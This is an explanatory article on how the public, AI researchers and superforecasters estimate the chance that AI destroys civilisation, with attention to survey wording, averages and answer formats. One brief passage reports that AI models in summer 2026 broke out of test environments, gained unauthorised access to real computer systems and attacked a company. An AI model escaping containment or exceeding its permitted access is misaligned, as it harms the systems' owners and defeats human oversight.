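# How the public judges the chance that AI could destroy civilisation

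## What the question means and how it reached the public

For some years pollsters and researchers have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy civilisation or wipe out the human race, and how likely that is. Most have surveyed Americans. A lay estimate is a judgement of likelihood by someone who is neither an AI specialist nor a trained forecaster. The answers vary greatly with the wording, so it helps to establish first what such a question can be about.

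### Likelihood, severity, worry and priority

Polls on AI risk often fail to distinguish four things. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens by some date. Severity is how much harm the event would do. Worry is a feeling, and its strength may not match the likelihood. Issue priority is how high a person ranks the matter among the problems that decide how they vote or what they pay attention to.

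People can hold four separate attitudes to an AI catastrophe: how likely they think it is, how bad they think it would be, how much they worry about it, and how much priority they give to guarding against it. Nobody could work out any one of these from the other three. A homeowner, for example, may think a house fire very unlikely, know that one would ruin the family, never lie awake over it, and still pay the insurance premium before almost any other bill. A poll that measures worry about AI can easily end up in a headline about likelihood.

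### How large a catastrophe

A civilisational catastrophe is the worldwide collapse of organised society or the death of a large share of humanity. Extinction is the extreme case, in which all or nearly all humans die. Since every extinction is also a catastrophe, a consistent person cannot rate extinction as more likely than catastrophe. This doesn't settle how much lower the estimate for extinction should be, and the best-known attempt to ask about both separately produced a wide gap between the two estimates.

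That attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in particular risks or superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They wrote down probabilities, argued over them in teams and revised them. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of all humans die within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. The table shows each group's median, the middle answer, for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI.

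| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 1 in 47, and the chance that it causes human extinction by then at about 1 in 263. One argument from the team discussions, which helps explain the gap, was that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. This is a reason to doubt extinction, but a tenth of humanity could still die without anyone in those places being killed.

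The date in the question affects estimates even more than the definition does. The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is about 200 times higher by 2100 than by 2030. Estimates also depend on what the question assumes. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (defined there as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with 0.225% without the assumption.

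For a later study, the institute chose a stranger threshold, "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". In a forum reply explaining the choice, Jhrosenberg defined such a collapse as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, lasting at least a million years. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt, though most people would surely call it the end of civilisation.

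The table contains no lay estimates, and none of its figures is known to be correct, so they can't show whether lay estimates are right or wrong. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side towards the other. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check on the questions that had come due, found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so the track record so far does not favour either side.

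The tournament also showed that people who rank AI first among dangers do not necessarily think it the most likely. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Yet when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the working time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, they gave AI the largest share. They put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as the more neglected problem.

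### What "p(doom)" stands for

People in the AI industry informally use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

News reports also use these terms loosely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has given a figure of 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes this as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) describes it as the chance of an "AI-driven catastrophe". The tournament's forecasts for 2100 put catastrophe at four to six times as likely as extinction, and the gap was wider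 for the earlier dates.

The feared causes are of two kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop.

Well-known figures in the field disagree widely about p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at 99.99%, and Elon Musk has put it at around 20%. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, regards any number as a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The public's answers can be just as scattered, so a survey's result depends heavily on which average is used.

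### Ten people, three averages

Suppose a pollster asks ten people for the chance, from 0% to 100%, that AI will cause a civilisational catastrophe by 2100. Their answers, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 90 and 90.

The mode, or most common answer, is 0%. The median, or middle answer, is 1.5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth of the ten answers when ranked. The mean, or average, is 19%, which is the sum of the answers (190) divided by the number of people (ten).

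No one in the survey gave an answer close to the mean of 19%. Two of the ten respondents said 90%, which accounts for nearly all of it. If one of them changed their answer to 10%, the mean would drop to 11%, while the median and mode would stay the same. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical respondent. The mean is still valid because it reflects the two answers of 90%, whereas the median would be the same if both had been 5%. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether those two people meant 90%, or whether they may have been expressing alarm or typing carelessly.

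A newspaper could choose among several headlines that are all true of these ten people: "Seven in ten see some chance of AI catastrophe", "One in five think AI catastrophe very likely" or, if the ten are Americans, "Typical American puts the risk under 2%".

### From an open letter to national news

The subject first drew wide press attention in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". A week later Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count has since passed 31,000.

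On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers.

Neither text gives a probability. The letter calls for a delay, and the statement is about priority, so a person could sign the statement whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure doesn't show how likely they thought the outcome was either, because "threatens" describes a chance of one in a thousand about as well as one in two.

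More warnings followed, but they reached smaller audiences. Lichtenberg compares their view counts on X. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had given way to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about one million.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

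On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The announcement had 159 million views two days later, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

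A reply from Evan Hubinger turned a resignation into an argument about numbers. Hubinger, who was not resigning, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he also called the risk from existing models "low". He was worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

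This statement was unusually definite for a p(doom) estimate because it gave an outcome and a deadline. The probability was also far higher than the tournament's figures. The AI experts there gave a median 1.1% chance of extinction by 2050, well after the end of Hubinger's decade, though they last revised their forecasts in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Coxon had said that many insiders thought a disaster was possible, Hubinger had said how likely he thought it was, and Marks had described how worried his colleagues were. The public heard these three different claims within about a day and could easily have taken them as one message.

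Politicians in Washington from both parties responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, opened an inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, one of the summer's incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence earlier that month.

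Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that doubters accused the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon, at least, had given up equity by leaving when he did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that the warnings led the news for a week. Before then, he wrote, politicians who discussed AI regulation at all had talked about jobs, data centres, electricity bills and civil liberties, and the risk of extinction had never become an established public concern, as nuclear war and climate change had.

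It is uncertain why this warning spread when similar ones had not. One explanation Lichtenberg offers is that the public had already turned against the industry. Surveys by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov both found that at least 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in their area. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a belief becomes more plausible to people just because they keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. Views on a social network are also a poor measure of what Americans in general believed.

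It did put a number in front of a very large audience. Axios observed that people inside a laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. People polled after September 2026 may well have seen that figure in the news.

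A common account of public opinion holds that people outside the field think the chance of an AI catastrophe is very low, but that their estimates are still concerning. Nobody can check whether the estimates are "very low" without specifying the outcome, the date and which average to use. "Concerning" can mean that the people who give low estimates are themselves worried, or that even a low chance of such a large harm ought to worry everyone else.

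## Surveys that ask for a percentage

Two large surveys have asked members of the public for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% in one and 2% in the other. Most people would call 2% very low, but few would say the same of 15%, which is only slightly less than the chance of rolling a six on a die. Whether the public sees the risk as very low therefore depends heavily on which survey one believes.

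### A poll of American adults in 2023

The 15% comes from an online poll of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023). It ran on 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies, and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed its attention checks. They estimated, as a percentage, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

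Members of Prolific are not a cross-section of the country, so Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who ran the poll, worked out how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted what a population with the real American mix of these traits would have said. An online poll cannot reach people who never use the internet, but they make up only about 7% of adults, so their answers would have to be very unusual to change the totals much.

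The estimated mean was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. Some 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero.

Although the most common answer was 1%, these figures fit together only if many people gave very high answers. Half of adults answered 15% or below, and some of them answered zero, so the lower half averaged at most 11%. For the whole population to average 26%, the upper half must have averaged at least 41%. It could have averaged as much as 52% if everyone in the lower half had answered zero.

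A journalist could use this poll to write that most people think extinction from AI very unlikely, or that the average person puts the chance at one in four. Both headlines stretch a real figure. The first relies on the most common answer, 1%, but the most common answer can still come from a minority, and half of adults here gave a figure above about 15%. Survey researchers sometimes attach words to percentages. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from an early American survey about global risks, labels anything under 5% "very unlikely" and 5–20% "unlikely". On that scale, the median American thought extinction from AI "unlikely", which is a weaker claim than "very unlikely".

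The second headline uses the mean, and someone who put the chance at 26% would have been more pessimistic than most Americans.

Elsey and Moss themselves warned that the mean may mislead and that a report should show the whole spread of answers. They also warned people who write about AI that "many" of their readers may start out thinking extinction very unlikely, and the data support the word "many". They added that people who answer in percentages may not understand well what the percentages imply. A respondent who means "practically never" and one who means one time in a hundred may both write 1%.

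The typical American's 15% was several times higher than the estimates some well-known commentators were giving at the time. Rethink Priorities cites 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% from the philosopher Will MacAskill, both of whom had thought about the subject a great deal. It also cites more than 90% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI.

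### The tournament's public survey

The 2% comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the survey respondents were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. The 912 respondents answered some of the tournament's questions. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

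The tournament's participants worked under very different conditions. Nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the winner, so the organisers tried out bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and also accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains this approach, and the institute hopes that these two skills will prove to be early signs of good long-range judgement. Participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. Karger and colleagues add that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others would be.

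One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled that a first forecast on a single pandemic question took about 90 minutes. Most members of the public probably spent far less time than that on an entire survey.

The graduates' answers were close to the experts'. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5% among graduates, 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' figure was 2%, slightly below the AI specialists' and about five times the superforecasters'.

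The graduates' agreement with the specialists may be a coincidence, because someone who has never thought about the matter and wants to give a small percentage is likely to choose 1, 2 or 5. When the institute later asked people to answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates were several orders of magnitude lower, which makes coincidence seem more likely.

The experts' figures have weaknesses too. The 3% is the median of only 29 AI specialists. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. One reader suggested that the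 experts who agreed to spend months on the tournament were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested this, but people who take extinction seriously seem more likely to volunteer for a tournament about it.

### What AI researchers answered, and who did not answer

The best-known estimate from AI researchers, 5%, comes from a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, ran the survey. One version of the question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. As with the public, high answers from some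 researchers pulled the mean well above the median.

Besides extinction, this question would include a future in which humans survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. It also has no deadline. Both features should make the answers higher than those to a question about extinction by 2100.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the point of view of people who expect disaster, and that some required respondents to assume machines will eventually be able to outdo humans at every task. The second objection does not apply to the question behind the 5% figure, which contains no such assumption.

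Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the question didn't specify how extinction would come about. It also gave no date, so two researchers who both answered 5% may have had quite different events in mind.

The more serious doubt concerns the people who didn't reply. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778, or roughly one in seven. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. She suspects that the survey attracted people who had fewer emails to answer or were keener to be heard. The median could also be too high if critics of such questions refuse to answer them, as Dietterich did. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it could be large because about six in seven of those invited didn't reply.

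Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding, which came partly from backers of effective altruism. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. Her team had also responded to earlier complaints that too few researchers had replied by inviting more people from more conferences. She argued that it matters whether most AI researchers think the danger is real, and that at least one survey should cover the question.

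Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, a doubt that applies equally to the public. The 2022 edition of the survey gives this some support. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the results suggest that researchers, too, may be choosing from a short list of convenient numbers.

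A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, to rate their agreement with statements instead of giving probabilities. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Field takes this as a sign that better explanations might change minds, but it could equally be that researchers who find the danger implausible see little reason to read about it.

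The table sets the medians in order.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| College graduates, mostly British and American | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
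| American adults, Rethink Priorities | 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% |

These surveys offer little evidence that ordinary people see much less danger than specialists do. One of the public's medians is slightly below the specialists' figures, and the other is well above them. American adults gave a higher mean estimate than the researchers (26% compared with 16.2%), even though the researchers' question covered more outcomes.

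### Numbers from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have mostly asked the public about outcomes other than extinction. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for a study that the Future of Life Institute published. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports how likely respondents thought "significant harm to humanity" would be if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, which looks like a percentage, and half thought such harm very likely.

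That result is weak evidence of how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Large job losses could count as significant harm, and the question excluded what many people hope will prevent such harm. A respondent could have answered 90 here and 1% to Rethink Priorities' question without being inconsistent.

Kestin and Soares did ask about extinction, but they surveyed an unusual group, the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk. They used the AI Impacts question, told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, and offered seven percentage bands instead of a blank to fill in. Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band.

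This is the highest figure from any of these surveys, but it can't be taken as the public's view. People who spend an evening hearing about human extinction are probably more worried than most, and nearly half of the 89 said they had already heard or read a great deal about the subject or were experts in it. The mean also depends on the answer bands. Kestin and Soares counted the lowest of the seven, "under 5%", as 2.5%, so a person who thinks the chance is one in a million counts the same as one who thinks it is one in 25. GovAI used the same bands and midpoints.

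The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The public sample is reweighted to match the American population, but it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so they have probably thought about forecasting more than most.

The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public's figure was 35%, the median expert's was 62% and the median superforecaster's was 70%.

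In 2022, the graduates in the tournament's public survey gave extinction from AI a much higher probability than the superforecasters did, but in 2026 the public thought a far smaller disaster only half as likely as the superforecasters did. Different people answered different questions four years apart, so the results don't prove that the public changed its mind. They do count against any simple rule that the public overestimates or underestimates the dangers of AI. The superforecasters expect an accident that kills 50 people but think the end of humanity highly improbable. The public's estimates may vary less with the size of the disaster.

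The public's figure may also be lower because the public expects AI to improve more slowly, and people who expect weaker AI have less reason to expect disasters from it. In an earlier round of the panel, in April and May 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

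The public gave the lowest probability of a deadly or very costly event, but it was also the least optimistic about AI. Only 42% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and almost 70% of the superforecasters.

The 2026 round also asked about a catastrophe of the size used in the tournament, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary gives no figure from the public for this question. The June 2023 poll therefore appears to be the latest national survey with a published percentage for how likely the public thinks extinction from AI is. It is more than three years old, and no pollster seems to have repeated it since the warnings of September 2026.

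### Why one survey produced 2% and the other 15%

The two surveys differ in who answered, when, where and what else the questionnaire contained.

Education is the most obvious difference, since the tournament's public survey included only college graduates. Perhaps graduates are more sceptical, or more comfortable with small percentages. The little evidence on scepticism suggests they are less sceptical. Bryson Gillette gave its respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Of those who scored high, 53% had been to college and 67% thought it very likely that advanced AI without safeguards would do significant harm, compared with 22% and 30% of those who scored low. Significant harm is much milder than extinction, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it makes education a doubtful explanation for a median seven times as high.

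The difference in dates looks like a more promising explanation, though public attitudes to AI seem to change slowly. The graduates answered around the time of the tournament, before ChatGPT came out. The Americans answered in June 2023, when extinction had just been in the news because some of the most famous people in the field had signed a warning about it. Rethink Priorities asked people in April 2023 how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, and asked again in June. Worry had barely risen. A random June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random April respondent, where 50% would mean no change.

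PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, lists surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory in which the share of Americans aware of extinction risk from AI rose from 7% to 15%. Even if every newly aware person had moved from a very low estimate to a very high one, that would be 8% of the population. That shift could raise the median noticeably if few answers were close to it, but hardly from 2% to 15% unless very few answers lay between those two figures.

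Nationality is harder to judge because good British figures are lacking. PauseAI also says the polling company Public First found that people in the UK put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, but its list does not give the poll's date, the sample size, the deadline in the question or whether the 9% is a mean or a median. The figure therefore does not help in choosing between the two surveys. If it is a median, the British are closer to the Americans of 2023 than to the tournament's graduates, but if it is a mean, the typical British answer may well have been 2% or less.

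The remaining possible explanation is that the two surveys asked different questions. The graduates considered AI alongside other threats, such as nuclear war, and also gave a figure for extinction from all causes together. Anyone who put that total at 5% could not consistently give AI a higher figure. The Americans in the 2023 poll gave a probability for AI without estimating a total, and they saw the Center for AI Safety's statement in the same questionnaire. Someone asked only about AI could answer 15% without noticing that this might imply an alarmingly high chance of extinction overall.

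The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors also excludes a ruined but inhabited planet, which many people may imagine when they hear the word "extinction". Both differences would lower the graduates' answers even if the two groups held the same beliefs about AI. Wording is therefore the most likely main cause, though the comparison can't prove it. Testing this would require asking similar people different versions of the question at the same time.

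## Experiments on how the question is put

After its 2022 public survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about extinction again, using a different answer format (such as a percentage, odds of "1 in X" or a scale of words). The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 2%, which most people would call low, to 1 in 30 million, which is practically zero.

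### The same people, asked again in odds

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the follow-up in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute first showed respondents about ten events with known probabilities, including a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

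| Outcome by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% in their first answers and 1 in 30 million in their second, a 600,000-fold difference. Their first answers implied that extinction from AI was 6,000 times as likely as a person's death from lightning, and their second that it was a hundredth as likely.

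These figures are medians, so a handful of people typing very long numbers could not have produced them. Extreme answers did matter in a related finding, the "unlikelihood effect", in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each separate pathway to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small subset of people with extremely low answers accounted for a substantial part of the effect.

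Neither set of numbers seems likely to reflect what people think about humanity's future. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years (the time from 2022 to 2100), humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. At 5% for every 78 years, it could expect to last about 1,500 years. Probably few respondents would have agreed with either prediction.

### Why the estimates fell

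One possible reason is anchoring, in which numbers shown in a question influence the answer. Respondents saw 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million just before they chose a number. The institute later asked the public again using a list without the lowest probabilities, and several people chose the lowest number on the new list, so their figures clearly depended on what they had been shown. But Karger pointed out that they may only have meant that the risk was very low. Someone who always picks the bottom of the list is ranking AI below everything else on it, and the particular number means little.

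A much older experiment suggests how strong anchoring can be. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues recruited 74 people through a student newspaper and asked them how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. The group given the larger number made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

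Estimates for rare causes of death tended to shift most. Botulism, a form of food poisoning, killed about two Americans a year. The average estimate was 379 in the group that saw the larger number and 88 in the other. For cancer, which killed about 328,000, the averages were proportionally much closer, at about 47,500 and 43,800. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

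A fiftyfold difference between the starting numbers therefore changed the estimate for botulism only about fourfold. An anchoring effect of that size could not explain a 600,000-fold drop. But the effect may be much stronger for extinction, because the students had at least read about deaths from various causes, while nobody has any experience of human extinction to compare with the number they are given.

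The original 2% may have been anchored too, even though respondents had seen no examples. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election predictions, where they usually range from about 5% to 95%, and see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents. Each format brings its own range of familiar numbers to mind, so there is no reason to treat the percentage as the true belief and the odds as a distortion.

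Percentages also leave little room for very small chances. Most people answer in whole numbers, so someone who believes the chance is one in ten thousand has to choose between 0%, which sounds like certainty, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. This rounding may explain many of the 1% answers in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll. It can't explain the whole fall in the institute's follow-up, because at least half of the original respondents had answered 2% or more.

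Some people use numbers as figures of speech. "Fifty-fifty" often means "I have no idea", and "1%" can mean "hardly". Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then suggested 15%. The median answer in the June 2023 poll was also 15%. If some of those Americans also thought of 15% as reassuring, they were less alarmed than their answers suggest.

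When people express chances as odds, the everyday phrase for "very unlikely" is "one in a million". A respondent whose view of AI hadn't changed could therefore write 2% the first time and 1 in a million the second, which is 20,000 times lower. That would leave a factor of only 30 to explain, and the example of the newborn president might account for it by prompting people to choose even longer odds.

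Karger also suspects that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because most everyday events are not that rare. If all large denominators feel much the same, the 30 million means little as a quantity, and respondents might have been equally content with one million or one billion.

These explanations could all be true, but they imply different things about the public. If anchoring explains most of the difference between the two formats, people had no settled estimate and took one from the questionnaire. If people were using figures of speech, they may have had a stable attitude, roughly "possible, but very unlikely", that came out as very different numbers in the two formats.

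### Separating the format from the examples

In the follow-up, respondents gave odds instead of percentages and also saw examples of rare events. The table lists the combinations the institute tried.

| | Without examples of rare events | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

Without data for two of the four combinations of format and examples, nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall. The order of the questions could also matter, because being asked again after reading the examples about lightning and presidents might have suggested to respondents that their first answers were too high.

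An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning new respondents to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Those answering in percentages would see any examples as percentages too, with death by lightning at about 0.0003%. If the examples caused the fall, people who saw them would give low estimates in both formats, but if the format caused it, people would give tiny odds even without examples. Another group could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

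Researchers could test the other explanations with a few more questions. Adding "I have no idea" and "practically impossible" as answer options would show how many people had been using 50% or 1% to mean those things. Researchers could check how well the same people understand large denominators by asking them about rare events whose probabilities are known. They could also ask, without using numbers, whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more or less likely than a given person's death from lightning, since the percentages and the odds imply opposite answers.

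Roughly this kind of experiment has been done for ordinary hazards. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people to judge unlikely hazards in different numerical formats, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some of them also saw a list of comparison risks. The format strongly affected the estimates, and seeing comparison risks did not weaken this effect. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while changing estimates of more common hazards relatively little.

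Both the odds format and the examples therefore probably lowered the institute's figures. But lower figures are not necessarily better measures of what people believe. Persoskie and Downs found no evidence that comparison risks made people's numbers agree more closely with their ratings on other scales.

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to about 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether examples improve such estimates on average.

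In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the tournament's organisers listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for further research. By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading an experiment on the subject. Participants forecast events whose frequency researchers already know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and the researchers compare the accuracy of different question formats. With forecasts from a few hundred people, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether that result would hold in a larger sample.

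Even a format that works well for lightning may not work for AI. Records show how often lightning kills people, but humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past rate to use. Karger hopes to connect the two cases with questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. The past rate is still useful for that question, but technology may have changed the rate by then.

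Paying people for accuracy might also help. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* describes experiments in which people overestimated the likelihood of rare events, but less so when they had an incentive to be accurate. However, the tournament's organisers had already found that such rewards were of limited use for forecasts about 2100.

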